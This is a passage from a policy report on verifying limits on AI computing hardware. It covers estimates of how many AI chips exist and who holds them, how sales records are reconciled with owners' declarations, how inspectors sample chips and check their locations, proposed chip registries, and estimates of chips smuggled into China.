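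The threshold also affects who must declare chips. At 10,000 H100e, the owners are mostly cloud companies, AI developers and governments. At 100, they include startups and university departments, and at 16, a few wealthy hobbyists. Scher and colleagues say that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s and that nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. They are right about consoles, but a gaming café with 41 RTX 5090s would have to declare them if the memory test were read literally.

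Small owners would also have to change the most. A company with more than 10,000 H100e could generally keep its chips where they are and accept cameras and inspectors. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move to a shared, monitored building, and their owners would use them over a network. Scher and colleagues don't think this is too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. It may be harder for a hospital that cannot send patient data off its premises, or a laboratory whose chips control an instrument in the same room.

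The threshold may have to fall from 16 H100e if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate, to about 5 H100e after one year and 1.8 after two. It would be below a single H100 by the third year and below a single RTX 5090 by the fourth.

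Under the draft, the head of its technical body can lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council led by the United States and China approves it. Inspecting every gaming computer would be impractical under any procedure. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer machines is possible and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research into better training methods, so that the threshold doesn't have to fall as far.

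That would move part of the burden from chip owners to researchers. Scher and colleagues put the number of people with the relevant skills in the thousands or tens of thousands, far fewer than the number who own a fast graphics card. But a restriction on research can fail without anyone noticing, since a new training method may fit in a short document. If one leaked, the regime would have to lower its threshold after all, and people who had legally bought a handful of chips would have to declare them.

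## Estimating how many chips exist and who holds them

Inspectors taking an inventory need a starting figure for the number of chips made, to compare with what they find. Nvidia and the other makers know how many they have sold but rarely publish exact numbers. A regime could demand their records, but inspectors would still want an independent estimate to check that the records were complete. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which bases it mostly on company accounts.

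### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia is the largest seller and the best documented. Each quarter it reports its revenue from data-center computing separately from its revenue from networking equipment and gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data turns that revenue into chips, one model at a time:

*chips sold = computing revenue × share from hardware × share from that model ÷ average price*

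In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. Between 95 and 99 percent of such revenue probably comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. Nvidia's comments to investors suggest that about 80 percent came from the H100 and the H200, which the model treats as one product with an average 2024 price of about $28,200. Taking 97 percent for hardware gives:

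*$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.8 ÷ $28,200 = 2.8 million chips*

The full model works quarter by quarter with more detailed shares, and it gives 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

The price is uncertain because Nvidia doesn't publish one, large buyers get discounts, and some reported prices cover a whole server. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38 percent more than the chips inside it, but other companies assemble most of the servers, so Nvidia collects only part of the difference. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip for 2024. The calculation above gives 3.2 million chips at the low price and 2.5 million at the high price.

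For July to September 2024, the central estimate is 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90 percent range of 676,000 to 930,000, or about 16 percent either way. The estimated total since 2022 is 4.3 million chips, and its error depends on whether the quarterly errors are related. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, leaving a range of about 6 percent either way. But if the assumed price is too high in every quarter, the errors are all in the same direction and the range stays near 16 percent.

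Sales by other vendors are harder to estimate. Google doesn't report how many TPUs it buys, so the estimate uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a price worked out from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Across all vendors, most of the 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

### Checks against company statements and components

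In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's sales outside China at 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips (mainly the B200 and B300). He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. For the same period, Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. At about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the rate Epoch AI uses, its total is about 7 percent, or almost 900,000 H100e, below Huang's, even though Nvidia is the vendor with the best data.

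The close match on Hopper chips is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that fixing a coding error in January 2026 pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had been.

Estimates can be far off when there is no company statement to correct them, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI first inferred the number largely from the size of Amazon's data centers. Its January 2026 data put the total at about 2.5 million, and it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. In February Amazon disclosed 1.4 million, and Epoch AI's correction lowered the world total by about 700,000 H100e. By then Epoch AI had also added roughly 800,000 H100e to its estimate for Google, because experts advised that newer, faster TPUs had replaced older ones sooner than its model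 assumed. The two changes almost canceled out, so the world total can look stable even when the figures for individual owners, which inspectors need, are badly wrong.

A separate check works like the uranium balance in South Africa. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components compares the supply of HBM and of advanced packaging with the amount of each that the estimated number of chips would have used. Advanced packaging is the step that joins the memory to the processor, which TSMC does with a process called CoWoS. The comparison allows for the months between making a component and shipping the chip, and for finished chips that Nvidia and AMD hold in inventory.

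If the counted chips account for much less high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than suppliers made, either someone stored the memory or the estimate missed some chips. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of HBM supply went to something other than the tracked chips, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on components. That fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new American export controls. The annual figures agree with those of outside analysts such as JP Morgan and TrendForce. This makes a very large error less likely, but the supply figures are also estimates, so the check could easily miss an error of a few percent.

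### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, using data that stopped partway through the last quarter of 2025. Those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, and including servers and buildings would roughly double that. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a fuller total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier.

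The same organization has lowered its estimate of growth. It first found that the computing power sold each quarter had multiplied by 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1, but that period includes the surge in orders in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The newer rate, measured since 2024, is 2.5 a year, which means sales double about every nine months. If the total has kept pace with sales, it reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, but the newest published figure is still 20 million.

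Cumulative sales also overstate how much computing power is running. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, though by late that year it needed only weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server manufacturer buys the chip, before the final customer has it. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if the lag is two quarters.

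The other 4 to 8 million H100e would have been in server factories, in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished data centers. Inspectors who visited only working data centers would have missed 20 to 40 percent of everything sold. Boxed chips are also easier to divert than chips installed in a rack.

### Who holds them

Ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, most of it in TPUs.

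Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, or a little more than 1 million H100e, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to China and 72 percent to the United States. Smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100e through 2025, could explain much of the difference between the two figures for China.

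| Owner, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Five large American companies | 71% | 14 million |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 5% | 1 million |
| Everyone else | about 24% | 5 million |

"Everyone else" includes xAI, whose two Colossus sites in Memphis had about 550,000 H100e, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave. It also includes governments, universities and thousands of smaller firms. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* on ownership that it has no definitive breakdown of the owners it doesn't name.

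The figure for everyone else, the group inspectors know least about, is also the least reliable because it is calculated by subtracting the named owners' holdings from the total. If the world total were 22 million H100e instead of 20 million, and the figures for the five companies and China were correct, the remainder would rise from 4.8 million to 6.8 million. A 10 percent error in the total would therefore produce an error of about 40 percent in the remainder.

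The companies that use chips often don't own them. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Inspectors would go to the cloud companies to locate the hardware, but they would also need the tenants' cooperation to learn what it was being used for.

### How concentrated the sites are

An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, uses public sources to catalog about 500 large AI machines built between 2019 and early 2025. It estimates that these held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in March 2025. The catalog includes only about half of the machines used for the 25 largest known training runs. Companies would presumably give inspectors their addresses, but inspectors couldn't locate most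 of the stock from public information alone.

Scher and colleagues fitted their Pareto distribution of cluster sizes to this list. If there were five times as many clusters for every tenfold cut in size, as in the earlier example, and the largest cluster had 200,000 H100e, as the largest on the list did, half of all computing power would be in clusters above 20,000 H100e. Another quarter would be in clusters of 2,000 to 20,000, an eighth in clusters of 200 to 2,000, and the last eighth in smaller clusters.

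The figures for small clusters are much less certain. Pilz and colleagues included a cluster only if it started up with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading cluster at the time. In March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100s. Below that size the curve is mostly an extrapolation, and the real number of small clusters could be several times higher or lower.

### What the total leaves out

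Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google and in 2024 for most others, so they omit many earlier, slower chips. Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, contained 27,648 Nvidia V100s but had less than a fiftieth of the performance of the 200,000-chip Colossus, or under 4,000 H100e. Leaving out such machines barely changes the total in H100e, but inspectors would still have to trace tens of thousands of boards.

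Epoch AI doesn't track chips made by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras. It thinks the makers it leaves out account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow. Ten percent would be equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Meta alone has installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most are probably far weaker than an H100. The model also sets sales of the L40, a cheaper Nvidia data-center card, to zero for lack of information, and it omits Amazon's newest chip, the Trainium3.

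The total excludes consumer GPUs and finished chips that makers haven't yet delivered. It includes chips in customers' warehouses but doesn't distinguish them from chips in use. It also includes every unit that has failed or that its owner has thrown away. As a count of existing hardware, the total is too low because it omits some vendors and old chips, and too high because it includes failed and discarded units. Nobody has measured how nearly these errors cancel.

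### How many chips could be missing

Suppose that the true number of H100e made by the end of 2025 was within 10 percent of the estimate, so between 18 and 22 million. That is a fairly generous assumption, given the 7 percent gap for Nvidia and the much larger one for Amazon. The most that could be missing is then:

*most that could be missing = estimate × 1.1 − chips located − chips shown to be destroyed or dead*

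If inspectors locate 19.5 million H100e and receive certificates for another 0.5 million that no longer work, the total matches the estimate of 20 million and the calculated unaccounted stock is zero. But if makers really produced 22 million, 2 million are missing and the accounts don't show it.

If inspectors located only 17.5 million chips, the accounts would show a gap of 2 million. The estimate could have been too high, with nothing missing, or production could have been 22 million, with 4 million missing. Both explanations are consistent with the estimate.

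Two million is an upper limit, and nothing in the sales data suggests that anyone is hiding that many, but it equals 200 clusters of 10,000 H100e. The estimate would have to be accurate to 0.05 percent to rule out even one such cluster. Huang's figures are too coarse for that. If he rounded to the nearest million, "4 million" could be off by up to half a million chips.

The gap also widens as the industry grows. A wrong price or a wrong guess about the mix of models makes the estimate wrong by a percentage, so the error in chips rises with the number sold. The table assumes an error of 10 percent throughout, and growth of 2.5 times a year after 2025.

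| Date | World total (million H100e) | Error of 10% (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 7 | 0.7 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 2 |
| End of 2026, projected | 50 | 5 |
| End of 2027, projected | 125 | 12.5 |

The error would stop growing once inspectors began counting new chips at the factory, because only chips made before then would have to be estimated. If a regime had started at the end of 2025, the uncertainty would have been 2 million H100e. If it started two years later, outside analysts would need to cut their error from 10 percent to 1.6 percent to keep the uncertainty that low.

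## Matching sales records and declarations to chips on the floor

A revenue-based estimate can't show whether 2 million H100e are missing, but inspectors can also trace individual chips. Accelerators have serial numbers, and the companies that made and sold them kept records. If a serial number appears on an invoice but no owner has declared it, inspectors know which chip to look for and can ask its last known buyer about it.

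### The trail one accelerator leaves

An H100 that TSMC made in 2023 passed through several companies before anyone switched it on, and each company kept records for its own purposes.

| Who has the chip | What they usually record | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Batch and wafer numbers, test results | Serial number of the finished board |
| Packager | Which processor and memory went into each package | The eventual customer |
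| Board maker | Board serial number, matched to an identity stored in the chip | The eventual customer |
| Server maker | Server serial number, list of parts, invoice | Parts that someone swaps later |
| Distributor | Invoice, delivery address, customs entry | Serial numbers of the chips, the real user |
| First owner | Asset register, warranty claims, support calls | Chips moved or written off |
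| Second owner | Perhaps a receipt | Almost everything else |

The trail of records is fairly good as far as the server maker, because manufacturers need to trace defects, but it usually breaks after that. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which add other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centers or cloud providers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He said that the chips smuggled into China came from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

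Customs entries give little information about which chips entered a country. An importer declares the type of goods, their value and their weight, but an AI server generally falls in the same broad tariff class as an ordinary one, and the form rarely lists the chips inside. Warranty and support logs cover only owners who ask for help, and someone who bought from an unauthorized reseller probably won't. A firmware or driver download may leave an internet address in the maker's logs, but a company can download one copy and install it on thousands of machines.

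Used chips are even harder to match to records. Suppose a cloud company sells its four-year-old A100s to a broker, who mixes them with other lots and sells them in batches of ten to buyers in several countries. The broker's only record may be an invoice for "40 used GPUs", and after another resale there may be no paperwork at all.

### Declarations, sellers' records and mismatches

Scher and colleagues start by requiring everyone with a covered cluster to declare it to their own government. The government then collects several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, startups such as Cerebras and Groq, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The declarations and sales records should both list every chip by serial number so that the comparison works well.

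Suppose sellers' records for a country list 50,000 accelerators and owners declare 48,500. Matching the serial numbers gives:

- 47,900 chips on both lists
- 2,100 chips that sellers recorded and nobody declared
- 600 chips that owners declared and no seller recorded

Investigators then go through the mismatches. They find that 400 of the undeclared chips failed under warranty and went back to the maker, 900 are still in distributors' warehouses, and 450 went abroad with proper export papers. That leaves 350 unexplained. The maker sent 400 replacements for the failed chips without invoicing them, which explains 400 of the declared chips that no seller recorded. The other 200 were imports that a foreign reseller never reported.

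Comparing only the totals would have undercounted the missing chips. Warehouse stock and exports explain 1,350 of the 1,500-chip difference between 50,000 and 48,500, so only 150 chips would seem to be missing. The actual number is 350, because the 200 unrecorded imports offset the loss of 200 other chips in the totals. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 350 H100s could complete a banned training run in about a month.

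A dishonest distributor could leave a sale out of its records, and the buyer could leave the same chips out of its declaration. Investigators can still catch this by doing a material balance for each company, as nuclear inspectors do for each plant. If a distributor bought 5,000 chips, has invoices for selling 4,600 and still holds 250, it has to explain the other 150. This works as long as the distributor's supplier reported its sales honestly.

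Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programs bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for chips from Nvidia, but much less so for a state with its own chip plants. They also rate sellers' records as very useful to a government looking for clusters of 1,000 H100e or more on its own territory, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. The lower rating makes sense because small buyers are more likely to have bought from a reseller or secondhand, which makes their chips harder to trace.

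### MIRI's registration schedule

MIRI's two-year schedule deals with the largest clusters first. Inspectors would go to the major data centers on day 1, mainly to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next nine days, authorities would use sales records and interviews with construction and maintenance workers to find the other clusters above 1,000 H100e. By day 100, owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would be moving their chips into monitored buildings, with international inspectors accompanying the major transfers. The rest of the two years would go to finding the smallest clusters.

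One can estimate the workload from the pattern of cluster sizes used earlier, in which each tenfold cut in size multiplies the number of clusters by five. If 20 million H100e followed that pattern and the largest cluster had 200,000, the numbers would be roughly these:

| Cluster size | Total number of clusters | Deadline | New clusters to register per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 H100e | 300 | day 1 | 300 |
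| Above 1,000 | 1,500 | day 10 | 130 |
| Above 100 | 7,500 | day 100 | 70 |
| Above 16 | 27,000 | year 2 | 30 |

The figures for small clusters could be off several-fold, but they show where the schedule is tight. A declaration and a guard at the door look achievable on Day 1, because the owners are large companies that know where their machines are. A full count would take longer. Ten inspectors at each site would mean 3,000 people starting work at once, whereas the IAEA carried out its 150 inspections in South Africa over almost two years.

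The day 10 target seems unrealistic unless governments have done most of the work beforehand. Investigators would have nine days to obtain records from server makers in several countries, put them into a common format and follow up the mismatches. Scher and colleagues do expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement begins, and to have cameras, buildings and trained staff ready.

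By day 100, most honest owners could probably have declared their chips, but many of the chips would not have moved. In this example, clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100e hold nearly 3 million H100e. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, housing them would take about 4 gigawatts including cooling, which is most of New York City's average power use. Existing data centers could take some of them, but few have that much spare power.

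The schedule also barely covers chips that nobody has installed yet, which Epoch AI estimated at 4 to 8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Warehouses and server factories would also need guards on the first day.

### Counting the chips in a building

The quickest way to count the chips is to count the servers in the racks and multiply by eight. This shows that the servers are there, but not that they contain working H100s. An inspector can open some servers and read the chip labels, but an owner can print false ones. Nvidia's management software also lists the serial number of each chip in a machine, but the owner controls the machine and could alter the list.

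A signed reply from the chip is better evidence. Nvidia's H100 and later data-center chips each hold a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to compute a reply that the inspector can check against the maker's records. Without the key, an owner can't produce the right reply, and a recorded reply won't match a new random number. Most older chips can't do this, so inspectors could give them a standard calculation and time it, since a cheaper board would take longer.

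A count is out of date as soon as somebody removes a chip, so Scher and Thiergart recommend cameras. Inspectors can also seal racks to show whether anyone has opened them, but technicians need to open racks for repairs. If 5 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center failed each year, technicians would remove about 14 a day. Inspectors would therefore need a log of every removal, camera footage to check it against, and the failed boards.

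Repeat visits work best with little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes an American bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, because owners who know the date can move equipment before the auditors arrive. Owners can also stage equipment for a visit, which is one reason to check the chips' identities as well as count them.

Inspectors also need access to the chips. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once said the company had studied the chips held by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for suspected smuggling, and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. He later told senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, The Korea Times reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had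 found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip in a large data center would take weeks, so inspectors would usually check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips are absent or false, and inspectors check *n* of them:

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>*

Suppose an owner lists 100,000 chips and 1 percent of the entries are false. If inspectors check 300 entries at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. At two minutes a chip, the checks would take ten hours. One false entry would justify a full count.

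Smaller frauds require far more checks:

| False entries among 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 3,000 |
| 16 | about 17,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Three hundred clean checks therefore give 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the list is false. That could still mean 1,000 missing H100s, enough to finish a banned run in 12 days.

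The number of random checks needed to detect fraud depends on the percentage of entries that are false and hardly at all on the length of the list. A sample that is large enough for one building can therefore be too small for a country. If a country declared 5 million chips, 300 checks would probably reveal a fraud of 1 percent, or 50,000 chips. Inspectors would need about 15,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting a fraud of 1,000 chips.

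Inspectors also have to choose individual chips at random. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 randomly chosen servers, or 304 chips in total, would be quicker. But if the owner had concentrated the 1,000 false entries in 125 of the 12,500 servers, inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of picking at least one of those servers. The owner must not be able to change the list after the draw or move a chip into place before the inspector arrives.

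Sampling the declared list cannot find a chip that was never on it, however large the sample. If the owner of 100,000 declared chips has another 5,000 in a different city, inspectors could check all 100,000 and find every entry correct, even though the declaration is incomplete.

Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts by starting from other records. Chip inspectors could similarly take a random sample from the sellers' lists and ask to see each chip, which might lead them to the 5,000. They could also pick chips at random inside a building and look for them in the declaration, which would reveal undeclared chips there. Neither method would find chips that were missing from the sales records and kept in an unknown building.

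### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Visits are expensive, so several proposals would have chips report where they are. A trusted server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. Since it has to go out and back:

*maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100*

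If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away.

American export controls may only require knowing that a chip isn't in China, but an exclusive regime needs to know whether it is in a declared building. A 500-kilometer circle around Singapore is too imprecise for that, since it includes large parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Scher and Thiergart count this imprecision as a possible benefit, because a chip can reveal its general location without revealing the exact site.

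Many chips already sold could join this kind of tracking after a software update. Avellar (2026) considers the method fairly cheap because it uses signing abilities chips already have (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Since owners can decline the update, Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with essential security patches, which would reach most honest owners but not someone hiding chips. They consider this tracking somewhat useful for clusters of about 100 H100e or fewer.

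A state might also be able to extract a chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue, because a computer in Singapore with a copied key could send signed replies in place of a chip in a secret data center anywhere. Until engineers have shown that a well-funded laboratory can't extract the keys, a signed reply is less reliable evidence of a chip's location when a government might be hiding the chip than when a smuggler might be.

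An owner can avoid the test by keeping a chip offline. Avellar also notes that the method gives little information while chips are being shipped or stored. Inspectors could treat a failure to respond as a reason to visit, but chips also go offline for ordinary reasons. If 1 percent of 10 million chips failed to respond in a given week, inspectors would have 100,000 to trace.

### Nvidia's software and the American bills

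Nvidia already has a limited version of this system, called Fleet Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware, customers install it themselves, and it estimates a chip's location from operating data and network delays. Using it was voluntary at first, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive every customer's location data. Nvidia then reportedly required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status.

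On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It also promised physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold nearly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by late 2025, so 100,000 is about 1.5 percent of those and a smaller share of today's stock.

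Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

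The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects this could mean on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. These differ greatly in strength, since an attestation is only a signed promise. Rehman, who quotes the committee's text but disclaims legal expertise, points out that the requirement would take effect up to a year after the act passed, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The text also calls for reports to the government when a check fails to rule out diversion, so exporters might have to report chips that stop responding.

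The act's main weakness for an inventory of existing chips is that it would require trackers only on chips exported or transferred abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, and chips there would not need trackers unless they left the country.

Enforcement would fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. In July 2026, Avellar described the bureau as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and doubted that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve these problems. Avellar would therefore use delay-based checks first and send inspectors only when something looks wrong. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the video. Private auditors could supplement the bureau's staff if the government set up a system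 to accredit them.

Tips from insiders would help a small agency choose where to look. *Stop Stealing our Chips*, a separate bill that the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### A permanent register and the objections to it

Without a register, inspectors would have to repeat much of the reconciliation each time they wanted a new count. A permanent register would work like the one many countries keep for cars. Each chip would have an entry with its serial number, model, owner and location, and whoever sold, moved or scrapped it would have to report the change. A buyer could look up a used chip before paying for it, which would make unregistered chips harder to sell openly.

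The Chip Security Act could start a chip registry, since it would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip it covers. PolicyRisk notes that licensed exporters might have to supply the data. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it. There is a strong case for starting early, because each unrecorded resale makes the chain of ownership harder to reconstruct.

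Companies object that such records expose their business. A list of Nvidia's customers, with quantities and dates, would show competitors who was expanding and how fast. Scher and colleagues propose letting each government see the complete records of companies on its own territory, while foreign inspectors see only samples. This would protect companies but be less reassuring to foreign governments, which would have to rely on the government they suspect for everything outside the sample. It would also favor the United States, which can demand Nvidia's records of its sales to China, while China has no similar power over the sellers that supply American data centers.

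The second objection is that a complete register would show a rival where a country's military and intelligence agencies keep their computers, and would give anyone who stole it a list of targets. Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's technical body keep sensitive information secure and collect as little of it as possible. They also cite the IAEA's rule against staff disclosing industrial secrets, but that rule would not help if hackers copied the register.

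Cryptography could reduce the amount anyone has to reveal. A government could publish a fingerprint of each entry in its list, a short code that nobody can turn back into the entry and that would no longer match if the entry changed. Inspectors would pick 300 fingerprints at random, and the government would reveal only those entries and let inspectors visit the chips. It couldn't rewrite the list after the draw, and the other entries would stay secret. Large sites would still be revealed quickly, because a site with 1 percent of the country's chips has a 95 percent chance of being in the sample. That may be acceptable, since most sites of that size are already visible in satellite images.

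The chip industry has also objected to the tracking itself. Nvidia argued in 2025 that "kill switches and backdoors" would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a stronger argument against remote shutdown than against location reports, which don't require a way to turn the chip off. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software makes "infeasible" hard to defend when customers cooperate, but "untested" still seems fair when the owner is a government trying to defeat the system.

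The column also warns that foreign customers will buy Chinese chips if American ones come with trackers. It notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The worry is reasonable if only the United States imposes the rule. Under a treaty that included China, Huawei's chips would have to be in the register too, and buyers would gain nothing by switching.

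## Smuggled and resold chips

Most smuggled accelerators start out with valid paperwork, and every invoice up to the first registered buyer may be accurate. The records become inaccurate later, when the chips move to an owner or a country that no document names. Inspectors would know from the serial numbers that the chips exist, but would look for them in the wrong place.

### How chips leave the records

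Some chips disappear from the records without anyone breaking the law. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some American companies with Chinese owners leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A domestic sale needs no export license, so the first record of such a chip would place it in the United States.

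Smugglers rely on the same gap. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank CNAS, describes the usual pattern. A front company in a third country, often in East or Southeast Asia, orders the chips and names itself as the end user. The chips then go to China, sometimes under a false description. In one case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company, so the seller's records would have shown the chips in Malaysia.

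Grunewald and Fist note that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days, while investigators can take years to expose it. In 2025, one US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

### How many chips reached China

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They built a probabilistic model from news reports, using factors such as the number of vendors and how many chips each one sells. As supporting evidence, they searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing were average, the total would be:

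*57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips*

Some of the listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have advertised the same stock. But the largest deals probably never appear on a public website.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 together and puts the total at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averages two calculations. The first follows the vendor method of Grunewald and Fist:

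*smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors*

The model's assumed range for 2024 is 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips. If 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, the total is about 146,000.

The second calculation starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing:

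*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected*

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and reporters detect around 25 percent of smuggling, and its estimate based on that rate has a median of 530,000 H100e. Twenty-five percent of 530,000 is about 130,000, so this is equivalent to assuming that a little under half of the alleged computing power reached China. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 10 percent would give 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 percent would give about 160,000.

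Two other estimates are roughly similar. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended CNAS's 2024 figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. Scher and colleagues at MIRI give only a range, from 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 1.5% (0.2 to 9%) |
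| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2.3% (1 to 6.5%) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 3.3% (1.5 to 8%) |
| MIRI | published in 2025 | none given | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.5 to 5% |

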